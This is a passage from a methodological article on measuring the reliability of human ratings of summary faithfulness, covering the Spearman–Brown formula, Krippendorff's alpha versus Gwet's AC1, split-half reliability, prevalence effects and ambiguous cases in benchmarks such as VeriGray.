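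Wong and Paritosh gave the formula only two ratings per word pair, and its predictions stayed close to the measured reliability up to 13 raters. Researchers can therefore run a small pilot, calculate r and decide how many raters to hire. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of how creatively language models draw, uses the formula in this way. In an earlier collection of human-rated drawings, a single rating of creativity had a reliability of 0.39 and drawings had a median of eight ratings, so the formula gives a reliability of 0.84 for the mean rating. *PainterBench* takes that as the level its own ratings should match.

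Reliable averages for summaries also require more raters than most studies use. Iskender, Polzehl and Möller (2021), in *Reliability of human evaluation for text summarization*, had 24 crowd workers rate each of 50 German summaries of forum posts. They split the workers at random into two groups of 12, 100 times, and the average correlation between the two groups' means was between 0.63 and 0.87, depending on the quality rated. When they compared groups of three with three workers from an earlier experiment, the correlation ranged from 0.2 to 0.75, depending on which three they drew. They recommend about ten workers per summary. The workers did not rate faithfulness as such, but studies of faithfulness also commonly use three raters.

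Averaging three ratings sometimes improves reliability very little. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health. A single rating had a reliability of 0.27 overall, while the mean of three had a reliability between 0.22 and 0.56, depending on the aspect of the response. The experts also disagreed systematically, because they worked from different clinical frameworks. Hiring more experts from the same schools of thought would make the average more stable, but the average of two incompatible views may be a score that no expert would defend.

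### Conditions for using the formula

The derivation requires the errors to be independent. If raters tend to make the same mistakes, for example because they misread the same ambiguous instruction, the errors cancel more slowly than the formula implies, or not at all.

The formula also assumes that raters are interchangeable, meaning that each additional rater is as reliable as the existing ones and agrees with them equally well. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies the formula to five language models used as judges. The models come from different companies and differ in systematic ways, so the paper treats the predicted reliability as an upper bound. Averaging more ratings does not remove differences between kinds of judge.

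The formula applies to averages of numerical scores. Its r is the intraclass correlation, which alpha estimates when raters use an interval scale. Hughes says that alpha still measures agreement for unordered labels, but that nobody can state precisely which property of the population it estimates. With an alpha for yes/no labels or an ordinal scale, the formula gives an approximation.

Many faithfulness benchmarks take a majority vote or require a unanimous one instead of averaging. Wong and Paritosh know of no formula for calculating the reliability of a vote from the reliability of single ratings. To estimate a vote's reliability, they suggest repeating the study or, where each item has many ratings, simulating repetitions with the bootstrap.

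The rule for combining votes can matter more than the number of raters. Suppose again that the source supports half of the sentences and each rater mislabels a random 10% of all sentences, so that alpha between two raters is 0.64. The majority vote of three raters is wrong on only 2.8% of sentences, and alpha between two panels of three would be about 0.89. If a sentence instead counts as faithful only when all three raters accept it, each panel will reject 27% of the faithful sentences because at least one member mislabels them, and two panels will often reject different ones. Alpha between the panels then falls to about 0.57, lower than for single raters. The SummEval labels in AggreFact follow a unanimous rule of this kind, so they could be less reliable than the agreement between individual raters suggests, even though several people rated every summary.

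### An experiment on faithfulness

The most direct evidence about faithfulness comes from Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*. They wanted to know which way of asking crowd workers about faithfulness gives the most reliable results. Four systems (BART, PEGASUS, ProphetNet and BERTSUM) each summarized 100 news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, where summaries typically have three sentences, and 100 from XSum, where they have one.

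Tang and colleagues divided the articles into blocks of five. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged all 20 summaries in each block, and no worker could do more than two blocks. Under one protocol, workers rated each summary's factual consistency with its article from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("very good"). Under the other, known as best–worst scaling, they saw the four summaries of an article together and had to pick the most and the least consistent, even if they could see no difference.

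The study reports both alpha, which measures agreement on single summaries, and split-half reliability, which measures how reliable the systems' average scores are. Tang and colleagues took the second measure from Steen and Markert's *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021). Steen and Markert randomly divided the judgments into two halves that shared no raters or articles, as if two teams had run the study separately. They averaged each system's scores within each half and correlated the two lists of averages. They repeated this procedure 1,000 times and took the mean correlation.

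The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers split a questionnaire in two and check whether people who score high on one half also score high on the other. Steen explains in *Holistic Evaluation of Text Summarization* that the systems take the place of the people tested, and the articles and raters take the place of the questions.

Tang and colleagues also tried a modified version of each protocol. They extended the rating scale from five points to ten. In the ranking protocol, they asked workers to also score, on a three-point scale, how far apart the best and worst summaries were, and used these scores as weights in the ranking. They call this second version value learning.

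| Protocol | Alpha, CNN/DailyMail | Split-half, CNN/DailyMail | Alpha, XSum | Split-half, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Ratings from 1 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best–worst choice | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best–worst choice with value learning | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

Every alpha in the table is below 0.667, most by a wide margin, so all eight sets of judgments fail Krippendorff's rule. Yet in six of the eight, the system averages had a split-half reliability of 0.88 or more.

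On CNN/DailyMail, best–worst choice did far better than rating. Workers had given most of these summaries a 4 or a 5, and Tang and colleagues think the forced choice made them look for differences they could ignore when rating. On XSum, where the summaries varied more in quality, rating did slightly better than best–worst choice at the system level. The ten-point scale and the value-learning scores raised both measures on both datasets, although the CNN/DailyMail averages were still unreliable with the ten-point scale.

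Best–worst choice shows which of four summaries is the most faithful, but not how many of them contain unsupported claims. This drawback matters particularly for faithfulness, because a team cannot learn from rankings alone how often its system produces such claims.

### Why system averages can be steadier than item scores

System averages can be reliable when single ratings are not, partly because they draw on more ratings. Each summary in the experiment had three ratings, but each system had 300, with 150 in each half of a split. Single ratings were noisy. Workers who repeated the task a week later changed their own ratings by 0.92 of a point on average, but much of that noise cancels out over 150 ratings.

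The Spearman–Brown formula works here too if r is the share of variance in single ratings that comes from differences between systems. Everything else then counts as error, including real differences between one system's summaries. Judging by the means and standard deviations that Tang and colleagues published for the five-point scale, that share was about 4.4% on XSum and 0.54% on CNN/DailyMail. With 150 ratings per system, the formula gives 0.87 for XSum and 0.45 for CNN/DailyMail. The reported split-half reliabilities were 0.93 and 0.46. So even a 4% share, which would be invisible in any single rating, is enough to make the averages fairly stable. (Both shares include some spread due to chance, which matters most on CNN/DailyMail.)

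Some raters are harsher than others, which is another reason averages can be reliable when single ratings are not. Suppose one rater gives the summaries from four systems 5, 4, 5 and 3, and a harsher rater gives the same summaries 4, 3, 4 and 2. They disagree about every summary, and interval alpha is 0.53. But they agree completely about how the systems compare, because the harsher rater's scores are all one point lower. Differences in severity lower alpha, but they don't affect a comparison of systems as long as each rater judges every system. Tang and colleagues ensured this by having each worker rate all four summaries of an article.

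In their data, workers did use different parts of the scale. The rating ranges of two workers on the same block overlapped by 67% on average for CNN/DailyMail and 88% for XSum. Best–worst choice removes severity, which may be another reason it did so well on CNN/DailyMail.

The same pattern appears in other kinds of evaluation. Steen and Markert had 60 crowd workers judge the coherence of 500 summaries and another 60 judge their repetitiveness, and ran each study once with ratings and once with rankings. Alpha was between 0.18 and 0.43, but split-half reliability was between 0.91 and 0.98. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) reports the pattern among professional translators who marked errors in machine translations. On a single document, the average Kendall correlation between two translators' rankings of the systems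 was 0.40 for English to German and 0.29 for English to Chinese. On all the documents both had judged, it was 0.69 and 0.85.

The English–Chinese translators agreed less than the English–German translators about single documents but more about the systems, so a researcher who used agreement on single documents to choose a dataset for ranking systems would have chosen the wrong one. Some of the difference is probably because the English–Chinese translators judged about 90 documents in common, whereas the English–German documents were split into groups of 25 or 26.

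### How much the split-half figures prove

A correlation across four systems rests on only four points, so chance can easily produce a high one. If the averages in the two halves were unrelated random numbers from a normal distribution, the correlation in a single split would be equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. It would be 0.46 or higher about 27% of the time, and 0.93 or higher about 3.5% of the time. Repeating the split many times reduces the effect of any particular split, but there are still only four systems.

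The high figure for XSum also depends heavily on one weak system. The average ratings on the five-point scale were 3.43 for BART, 3.35 for PEGASUS, 3.29 for ProphetNet and 2.79 for BERTSUM. BERTSUM is likely to score well below the rest in any two halves of the data, and that alone produces a strong correlation. The other three are within 0.14 points of one another, and the split-half figure is weak evidence that a new study would put them in the same order. On CNN/DailyMail, the gap between the best and worst of the four systems was only 0.16, so differences between systems contributed less to the correlation between halves.

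Comparing rating protocols partly tests whether the averages are reliable. On XSum, BART ranked first and BERTSUM last with five-point ratings, ten-point ratings and best–worst choices. On CNN/DailyMail, BART again ranked first each time, but the order of the other three systems was different under each protocol. It is reasonable to conclude that BART was the most faithful of the four, but the results don't show how the others compare on CNN/DailyMail.

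Riley and colleagues found the same problem with average correlations, which were dominated by pairs of systems so far apart that almost any study could distinguish them. They therefore used a stricter measure, the probability that every significant difference found in one study has the same direction in a repetition. If only the easy pairs keep their direction, the repetition counts as a failure.

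The split-half figures are too low in one respect, because each half contains only half of the data and averages from the full study are more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2 converts a split-half reliability of 0.46 to 0.63 for the full study, and 0.93 to 0.96.

The scores of single summaries are still unreliable. For five-point ratings on CNN/DailyMail, alpha was 0.0443 before rounding, so the mean of three ratings has a reliability of about 0.12. To reach 0.80, the study would have needed 4 × 0.9557/0.0443, or about 87 raters per summary, which means 34,800 ratings for this dataset instead of 1,200. These figures are approximate because the paper does not name the distance function it used to calculate alpha. On XSum, 15 raters per summary would be enough. Wong and Paritosh's argument therefore supports using these ratings to compare systems, at least on XSum, but it does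 not support using the three-rater means as reference labels for testing an automatic judge on individual summaries.

### More raters or more documents

A team with a fixed budget has to choose between rating each summary several times and rating more summaries once. Wong and Paritosh's argument might seem to favor the first option, but for ranking systems the second is usually better. Suppose a system's quality varies from document to document with variance D, rating errors have variance E, and the team collects k ratings on each of n documents. If the errors are independent, the variance of the system's average is

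D/n + E/(nk)

The budget fixes the total number of ratings, nk, and therefore the second term, but the first term still shrinks as n grows. With 300 ratings per system, the first term is D/100 if 100 documents are rated three times each, and D/300 if 300 documents are rated once each.

Steen and Markert confirmed this by drawing small samples from their data. With the same number of judgments, designs with one rating per summary reproduced the full study's system scores at least as well as designs with repeated ratings, and mostly better. Riley and colleagues also recommend a single rating per item, but caution that the balance of errors may differ in other tasks.

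*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In simulations based on real ratings of offensive and toxic posts, even five to ten ratings per item were often too few to show that one model was better than another. With a fixed budget, it could work better to rate fewer items and collect as many as 100 ratings on each.

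The two recommendations suit different purposes. In Homan and colleagues' simulations, the models produce ratings, and the better model is the one whose ratings are closer to people's on each item, so the human score for each item has to be accurate. The same is true when researchers test an automatic judge of faithfulness against human ratings of individual summaries. In Steen and Markert's study, people rate the systems' output directly, and errors on single items average out. Researchers who want to use one set of ratings for both purposes will have to compromise.

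Both calculations are too optimistic when a few raters give most of the ratings, because each person's ratings reflect that person's habits. Some raters are lenient with every system, which is harmless if they judge all of them, but others prefer a particular system's style. A thousand ratings from three people contain only three independent samples of such preferences. Steen and Markert simulated studies in which three raters judged 100 documents and all systems were equally good. Standard significance tests, which ignore who gave each rating, gave false positives in about 40% of the trials instead of the intended 5%.

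Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, found the same kind of overconfidence in safety ratings of chatbot conversations. With 5,000 ratings, a comparison of two models had a p-value of 0.019 when they ignored which ratings came from the same person, and 0.045 when they took this into account. Readers therefore need to know how many people gave the ratings, and a study that reports only "three ratings per summary" could have used three people in total or 300.

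### Errors that all raters share

Averaging removes errors that differ from rater to rater, but not errors they all make. If every rater accepts the true but unsupported sentence about 1889, the mean of 100 ratings will be extremely stable but as wrong as a single rating.

The Spearman–Brown formula cannot detect this. Add a third component to the model, an error with variance C that is the same for everyone who rates an item. Two raters then agree partly because both see the item's true quality and partly because both make the same mistake, and the reliability of a single rating becomes

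r = (T + C)/(T + C + E)

The reliability formula counts error that raters share as true variance. If true variance (T) is 2, shared error (C) is 1 and individual error (E) is 7, r is 0.30 as before, and the mean of ten raters again has a reliability of 0.81. As the number of raters grows, reliability approaches 1, but at least a third of the variance in the averages is still error.

Wong and Paritosh acknowledge that some readers will be uneasy about gaining reliability by collecting more ratings instead of improving the instructions. They advise researchers to report both the agreement between single raters, which is evidence about the rating process, and the k-rater reliability, which is evidence about the scores people will use. They leave open whether the usual cut-offs should apply to k-rater reliability.

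High reliability doesn't guarantee that an average measures faithfulness. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) calculated a reliability of 0.83 for the mean of five crowd workers' consistency ratings in SummEval and 0.96 for the mean of three experts' ratings of the same summaries, but the correlation between the two means was 0.006.

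## The view that lopsided scores make alpha misleading

When a system works well, raters label nearly all of its sentences "supported". Alpha can then be close to 0 or negative, even though the raters agree on most sentences. Researchers call this the prevalence effect because it depends on the share of items in each category, known as prevalence. Several statisticians and communication researchers consider it a flaw in alpha and would rather use a different measure than discard the ratings.

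### The same raw agreement with a different alpha

In the earlier ten-sentence example, two raters agreed on four "supported" and four "unsupported" sentences, and alpha was 0.62. Suppose they again agree on eight sentences, but label all eight "supported". Of the remaining two sentences, each rater labels a different one "unsupported" and the other "supported".

| | Supported | Unsupported | Total |
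|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Unsupported | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 2 | 20 |

Observed disagreement is still 4/20, or 0.20. But only two of the 20 labels are now "unsupported", so two labels drawn at random rarely differ:

De = (18 × 2 + 2 × 18)/(20 × 19) = 72/380 = 0.189

alpha = 1 − 0.20/0.189 = −0.06

Raw agreement is 80% in both examples, but alpha has fallen from 0.62 to slightly below chance.

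With these 20 labels, alpha can only be 1 or −0.06, depending on whether the two "unsupported" labels fall on the same sentence. If they had, the raters would have agreed on all ten sentences and alpha would be 1.

Yarnold (2016), in *ODA vs. π and κ*, discusses a published table with the same pattern, in which two raters never both put the same item in the "negative" category. For the same ratings, two measures of agreement were above 88.8% and two others were below −2.3%.

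### The critics' case and Gwet's AC1

Feinstein and Cicchetti described this problem in 1990, in two articles on kappa in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*. Gwet (2015), in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, summarizes their two paradoxes. First, if expected agreement is high, the correction for chance turns high raw agreement into a low kappa. Second, kappa can be higher when two raters' totals are unbalanced. Gwet holds that both paradoxes apply to every coefficient that calculates expected agreement as alpha does. The first clearly applies to alpha, but the second is less of a problem because alpha pools the raters' labels. When one rater in the earlier example became more lenient than the other, Cohen's kappa rose but alpha stayed at 0.62.

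Gwet objects to calculating expected agreement as if raters had produced all their labels by chance. A rater who reads a plainly supported sentence and accepts it is not guessing. In Gwet's view, at most a small share of ratings could agree by chance, and the distribution of the labels indicates how large a share. Raters who guess should use all categories about equally often, so expected agreement should be highest when the labels are evenly spread and fall as one label becomes more dominant.

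His coefficient, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different expected agreement. If there are q categories and π(k) is the share of labels in category k, then

expected agreement = (1/(q − 1)) × the sum of π(k) × (1 − π(k))

With two categories this is 2π(1 − π). In the lopsided example, π is 0.9 for "supported", so expected agreement is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and

AC1 = (0.80 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) = 0.76

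For the same labels, the expected chance agreement in Fleiss' kappa is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. With two categories, the expected chance agreements for kappa and AC1 always add up to 1, so one falls as the other rises. In the balanced example, both are 0.50, and both coefficients are 0.60.

The choice of coefficient can matter for less extreme data too. Gwet reanalyzed Hayes and Krippendorff's newspaper ratings. When he treated the four categories as unordered, AC1 was 0.51 and alpha was 0.48. When he used the interval distance, the weighted version of AC1 was 0.85 and alpha was 0.76. Only the weighted AC1 is above the 0.800 cut-off, but Krippendorff proposed that cut-off for alpha, and it has no clear meaning for a coefficient that corrects for chance differently.

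Zhao, Liu and Deng (2013) broadened the criticism in *Assumptions behind intercoder reliability indices*. They identified 24 assumptions behind the measures of agreement in use and illustrated them with 13 paradoxes and nine "abnormalities". *We Agreed to Measure Agreement*, a later defense of their work, summarizes them as finding that all 22 measures they reviewed make unrealistic assumptions about how raters behave, and that alpha makes the most. Krippendorff replied that the authors had been "led astray by strange, almost conspiratorial uses of language". According to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), such complaints have become more common since 2013, but alpha still dominates communication research and Cohen's kappa still dominates most other fields.

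The critics do not agree on a replacement. *Factors affecting intercoder reliability* (2013) used simulations to find the measure least affected by prevalence and rater bias, and preferred Maxwell's RE to alpha, kappa and AC1. For yes/no labels, Maxwell's RE is twice the raw agreement, minus 1, which is 0.60 for both ten-sentence examples. Giving both the same score is an advantage only if reliability should not depend on prevalence, which Krippendorff denies.

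### Krippendorff's answer

For Krippendorff, alpha measures how far the ratings reflect differences between the items. It is 0 when raters cannot tell the items apart, or when they assign labels at random in the proportions found in the data. Expected disagreement is therefore a benchmark for how much raters would disagree if the labels had nothing to do with the texts, and it does not have to describe what they actually did.

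On this view, ratings that hardly vary contain little evidence of reliability. Two thermometers stuck at 20 degrees will show the same temperature all day, and nobody could tell from their readings that they are broken. If both raters had labeled all ten sentences "supported", observed and expected disagreement would both be 0, so alpha would be undefined. Nobody could tell from the labels whether the raters had read every source with care or just clicked the same button ten times.

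Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2004), in *A Call for Standardization in Content Analysis Reliability*, respond to an earlier version of this argument, in which Krippendorff wrote of "broken instruments" and coders "who fell asleep". They had expected many of their variables to vary little, had tested their coding instrument extensively, and knew that their coders had done the work, so they felt justified in concluding that the characteristics they were looking for were rare. Their reply is reasonable, but it relies on what they knew about the coders and not on the ratings. Two of the three authors had done the coding, so a skeptical reader would want other evidence.

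The dispute is partly about what reliability means. *Do not force agreement* (2016), another reply to Krippendorff, argues that reliability coefficients indicate agreement between coders, and that high agreement on a very easy task is true agreement. On that view, −0.06 would be an absurd result for raters who matched on 80% of sentences. But it is about right if a coefficient should measure whether raters can distinguish supported from unsupported sentences, because a rater saw a problem only twice, and both times the other rater did not.

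AC1 can also mislead, because it can be high when raters are guessing. Suppose two raters never open the source and each label a random 90% of sentences "supported". They will match on about 82% of sentences. Alpha will be close to 0, but AC1 will be (0.82 − 0.18)/0.82 = 0.78, slightly higher than in the example. Gwet could answer that real raters don't behave like this, but low-paid crowd workers who have noticed that most answers are fine might come close, and their AC1 would still be high.

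Prevalence also affects how far a single label can be trusted. Suppose each rater independently catches 80% of unsupported sentences and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones. The table shows the effect in a large sample as unsupported sentences become rarer.

| Share of sentences that are unsupported | Raw agreement | Alpha | AC1 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 94% |
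| 5% | 89% | 0.33 | 0.87 | 46% |
| 2% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.89 | 25% |

The raters are equally skilled in every row, yet alpha changes, which supports the critics' complaint that alpha is a poor measure of skill. But when only 2% of sentences are unsupported, three out of four flags are false alarms, so using one rater's flags to block sentences would mostly block supported ones. As unsupported sentences become rarer, alpha falls along with the share of flags that are correct, whereas AC1 rises.

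### A Danish encyclopedia and an alpha of 0.01

*The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) provides an extreme case. It compares five search methods for a system that answers questions from the Danish National Encyclopedia's roughly 240,000 articles. Three people independently scored 100 answers from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, relevance to the question and the quality of the retrieved articles.

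| Quality | Mean human score | Alpha | Correlation with the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.78 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Relevance | 4.18 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Retrieval | 4.21 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

The last column gives the Spearman correlations between the average of the three human scores and the score from Qwen3-32B, a language model used as a judge. Spearman correlation measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the answers.

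Hussain and Nielbo attribute the alpha of 0.01 to the distribution of the scores rather than to real disagreement. They incorrectly argue that even perfectly consistent raters would have an alpha of about 0 if nearly every item received the same score. If all three raters gave one answer a 3 and the other 99 a 5, observed disagreement would be 0, expected disagreement would be positive, and alpha would be 1. Alpha would be undefined only if all 300 scores were identical.

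When most scores are near the top of the scale, a few disagreements can lower alpha sharply. If two raters label 100 sentences and both flag only the same one, alpha is 1. If one of them also flags a second sentence, alpha drops to 0.66. One more unmatched flag lowers it to 0.49, although the raters still agree on 98 sentences.

In *Towards objectively evaluating the quality of generated medical summaries*, Moramarco, Savkov and colleagues (2021) found both high and low alphas among scores near the maximum. Three physicians counted the total facts and the correct facts in each of 40 short summaries of medical reports. The resulting accuracy scores averaged between 0.97 and 1.0 for each of the four systems, yet alpha for accuracy was 0.87. The physicians found only one hallucination, a statement that a patient's weight had dropped "from 201 pounds to 201 pounds", and all three scored the system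 responsible below 1, so the high alpha depends largely on a single summary.

The same physicians rated the summaries' coherence, and 91.67% of their ratings were "coherent". Alpha was only 0.40, which Moramarco and colleagues attribute to the imbalance. But the physicians also disagreed about which summaries to mark down. Going by the published percentages, they gave ten ratings below "coherent", spread over seven summaries. When one physician found a summary less than fully coherent, another physician did so only 30 to 40% of the time.

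The Danish raters must have disagreed in a similar way. Their mean of 4.78 over 300 scores means that they deducted about 66 points in all, so their scores varied somewhat. With an alpha of 0.01, they agreed on which answers deserved deductions about as often as chance would predict. Hussain and Nielbo have good evidence that the raters considered most answers faithful, but not that they agreed about the exceptions.

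The correlation of 0.59 is then hard to explain. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if a single score has a reliability of 0.01, the mean of three has a reliability of about 0.03. In the simple model behind that formula, if the errors in the mean and in another score are unrelated, the expected correlation between the two is at most the square root of the mean's reliability. That is about 0.17 here, even for a perfect judge. A correlation of 0.59 would require single scores with a reliability of at least 0.15.

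Part of the gap may be sampling error, since an alpha from 100 answers with few low scores is very uncertain. If some raters were consistently harsher than others, that would also lower alpha without changing how the answers rank by average score. Alpha also depends on the distance function, and Hussain and Nielbo do not say which one they used.

Another possibility is that one rater supplied most of the information in the averages. Suppose one person gave 33 answers a 3 and the rest a 5, while the other two gave every answer a 5. The mean would again be 4.78, and interval alpha would be −0.12. Yet the averages would rank the answers exactly as the first rater did, and a judge that agreed with that rater would correlate well with the "human" scores. Publishing each rater's scores would show whether this happened. Until then, the correlation suggests that the averages contain some information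 about faithfulness, but it does not show that the three raters shared a standard.

Hussain and Nielbo also report that the judge's faithfulness scores differed from the human averages by 0.18 points on average. This is a weak result because the scores are so lopsided that giving every answer a 5 would have been off by only 0.22.

### The purpose of the ratings

*UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) used different agreement coefficients for different tasks. The benchmark contains 2,025 pairs of source texts and summaries from nine domains, including news, medical literature and meetings. In one task, three crowd workers checked each summary sentence for factual errors. Alpha averaged 0.60 and ranged from 0.42 for medical literature to 0.78 for everyday conversation and lifestyle articles. In another task, workers checked whether "key facts", short statements that language models had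 extracted from the sources, were correct, relevant and important. Because the labels in this task were very unbalanced, Lee and colleagues reported AC1 instead of alpha. It averaged 0.88.

The AC1 of 0.88 does not show that the workers were much more reliable at checking key facts. They approved 2,509 of the 2,673 key facts, or 94%. If 94% of the individual labels were also positive, an AC1 of 0.88 would correspond to an alpha of about 0.06. If only 90% were positive, alpha would be about 0.45. AC1 alone does not show which of these values is closer to the actual alpha.

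Whether AC1 was a good choice depends on what the labels are for. The high AC1 is relevant if researchers only want to know that most of the extracted facts are usable. But the check was meant to remove the bad ones, so they need to know whether different workers would have removed the same 6%. Alpha measures this more directly. The same is true of checking summaries for errors, where Lee and colleagues did use alpha.

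The lopsided ten-sentence example can be read in the same two ways. Each rater accepted nine of the ten sentences, so a team that wants a rough faithfulness rate has two estimates of 90%. Those estimates need some caution because the raters flagged different sentences. If the other eight sentences are faithful, the true rate is 80% if both flags are right and 100% if both are wrong. The ratings do not help a team that wants to detect errors, because the raters did not agree that any sentence was unsupported. However high AC1 is, these ratings could not serve as reference labels for testing whether an automatic judge finds errors.

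### Getting evidence about rare errors

The simplest remedy is to report agreement separately for each label. A label's agreement is the number of its matching entries in the coincidence matrix divided by the label's total. This gives the probability that a second rater would choose the label if the first one did. In the lopsided example it is 16/18, or 89%, for "supported" and 0/2, or 0%, for "unsupported". In the balanced example it is 80% for both. These figures are more useful when the paper also gives the counts, since 0 out of 2 is much weaker evidence than 0 out of 50. Artstein recommends such detailed reporting in a chapter on agreement among annotators, because a single coefficient can conceal differences between items, labels and raters. He would use agreement studies to explore the data as well as to accept or reject an annotation scheme.

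Separate figures don't help much if a sample contains only two or three errors. Researchers can instead add texts that are likely to lead to errors. For UniSumEval, Lee and colleagues had nine models summarize 200 texts from each domain and used a language model to find the texts that led to hallucinations. They kept 25 such texts per domain. Human raters confirmed a hallucination in at least one summary for 93.3% of the selected texts.

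An enriched sample is a better test of whether raters agree about errors, but its alpha doesn't apply to ordinary output. In the table of equally skilled raters, alpha was 0.58 when half of the sentences were unsupported and 0.18 when 2% were. A sample chosen with the help of an automatic judge will also contain too few of the errors that the judge tends to miss. Researchers who want to know how often a system makes unsupported claims still need a random sample.

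The third remedy is to plant errors. If a researcher changes a date in a faithful sentence so that it contradicts the source, the researcher knows the correct label and can measure how many errors each rater catches as well as how often raters agree. In Lee and colleagues' study, 20% of the tasks were checks with predetermined answers. The workers could see an automatic judge's verdict on each summary sentence, and the checks were meant to catch those who simply accepted it. Even with this precaution, the alpha of 0.60 may be higher than the same workers would have reached without seeing the verdict.

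Whole benchmarks can consist of planted errors. Lee and colleagues describe SummEdits as one in which language models edited sound summaries to make them false. Such errors may be easier or harder to spot than a system's own, so the edits should resemble real mistakes. Planting only a few errors also leaves the detection rate uncertain. A rater who finds 18 out of 20 has a detection rate of 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Even so, 20 false claims among the Danish encyclopedia's answers would have shown whether the raters who gave so many fives could notice an unsupported statement.

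## The view that disagreement shows unclear cases

Researchers know the correct label for an error they planted, but not for other items. Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that some items have no single correct label. If careful raters can reasonably disagree about an item, a low alpha is partly due to the texts. Better raters would still disagree about such items, and adding more raters would only give a more precise estimate of how opinions divide.

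Plank's argument covers labeling in general. People agree on whether a picture contains a bird, so the majority answer can be treated as correct. They agree less on whether a comment is toxic, or on what someone means by answering "Everything ok?" with "I'm just mad at my agent". Plank calls such plausible differences human label variation. She avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all be right, and she counts slips of attention as errors, not variation. Of the tasks she discusses, the closest to judging faithfulness is natural language inference, where people decide whether one sentence follows from another. She reports that a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data.

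Many researchers still aim for one correct label. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, describe the ideal as labels on which many experts agree perfectly, and they collected up to six ratings per item for their own benchmark. If Plank is right, some items can never have such labels, and taking a majority vote on them hides the disagreement.

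*Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to summaries. A summary may have two plausible readings, one faithful to the source and one not. If some raters think of only the first reading and others of only the second, agreement will be low however good the raters are.

### Outside knowledge

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* gives the example of a news report that says the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and had six by 1986. A summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. Golf fans know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, so they will find the summary fully supported. A rater who doesn't follow golf may reasonably mark it as unsupported, because the report mentions jackets but not titles.

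*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case in an older benchmark, where the label depends on knowing that "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club. Instructions often don't settle such cases, and the guidelines by Rashkin and colleagues are based on a generic reader whose knowledge no rater exactly shares.

A stricter rule would help, such as telling raters to use only the source or to accept whatever a reliable website confirms. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice in question answering, where a true detail missing from the short reference answer counts as a hallucination if raters judge faithfulness but not if they judge factual correctness. Two raters who followed written instructions to judge factual correctness, and could look facts up, reached a kappa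 of 0.81 on 300 answers. The study did not test a vaguer instruction, and short answers are easier to check than summaries, but the result is some evidence that raters can agree well once they know which standard to use.

Even the instruction to "use only the source" leaves some cases unclear, because reading a source requires knowing its language. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* treats knowledge of vocabulary, grammar and usage as part of every document, and facts about the world as external to it. But the two can be hard to separate. For a golf fan, "green jacket" is practically another word for a Masters title. Seo and colleagues classify knowing that H₂O means water as outside knowledge, although many people would call it vocabulary.

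### Wording with two readings

Other cases are unclear even to raters who know the same facts. In another example from *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, a news report says that plans for a chemical plant in Xiamen provoked a backlash in 2007, which led the local government to move the plant. A summary says the plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The report supports this sentence if "in 2007" refers to the protests, but not if it refers to the relocation, because the report doesn't say when the plant moved.

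Koupaee and colleagues discuss a summary in which Angela Merkel speaks "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The phrase could mean that she spoke after Brexit and after Trump's comments on climate change, which fits the source, or that Trump had commented on both subjects, which doesn't. A rule about outside knowledge wouldn't help a rater choose between these readings. The rater can only guess which one to use or record that there are two.

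### How common unclear sentences are

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* introduces VeriGray, a benchmark that gives both kinds of unclear case their own labels. Raters follow a decision tree. They first set aside sentences that state no fact, such as "would you like to learn more?". For each remaining sentence, they ask whether the document alone implies it, whether the document contradicts it, and, if neither, whether the document and outside knowledge together imply it. A sentence is ambiguous if different readings of it lead to different labels.

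| Label | Definition | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | The document implies the sentence and contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in it | 61% |
| Implicitly supported | The document implies the sentence, but without an equivalent for every part | 13% |
| Out-Dependent | The document implies the sentence only in combination with outside knowledge | 9% |
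| Fabricated | The document neither implies nor contradicts the sentence, and outside knowledge doesn't support it | 12% |
| Contradicting | The document implies that the sentence is false | about 3% |
| Ambiguous | Different readings receive different labels | under 1% |

The shares come from 2,044 sentences in 412 summaries by several language models. In total, about 74% of the sentences were faithful and 15% unfaithful. The raters were two graduate students who had published on trustworthy AI. A second rater reviewed each label, and five language models then checked the labels outside the two unclear categories for possible mistakes. Review by a second person can catch errors, but it doesn't measure agreement as an independent second rating would, and the paper reports no agreement figure.

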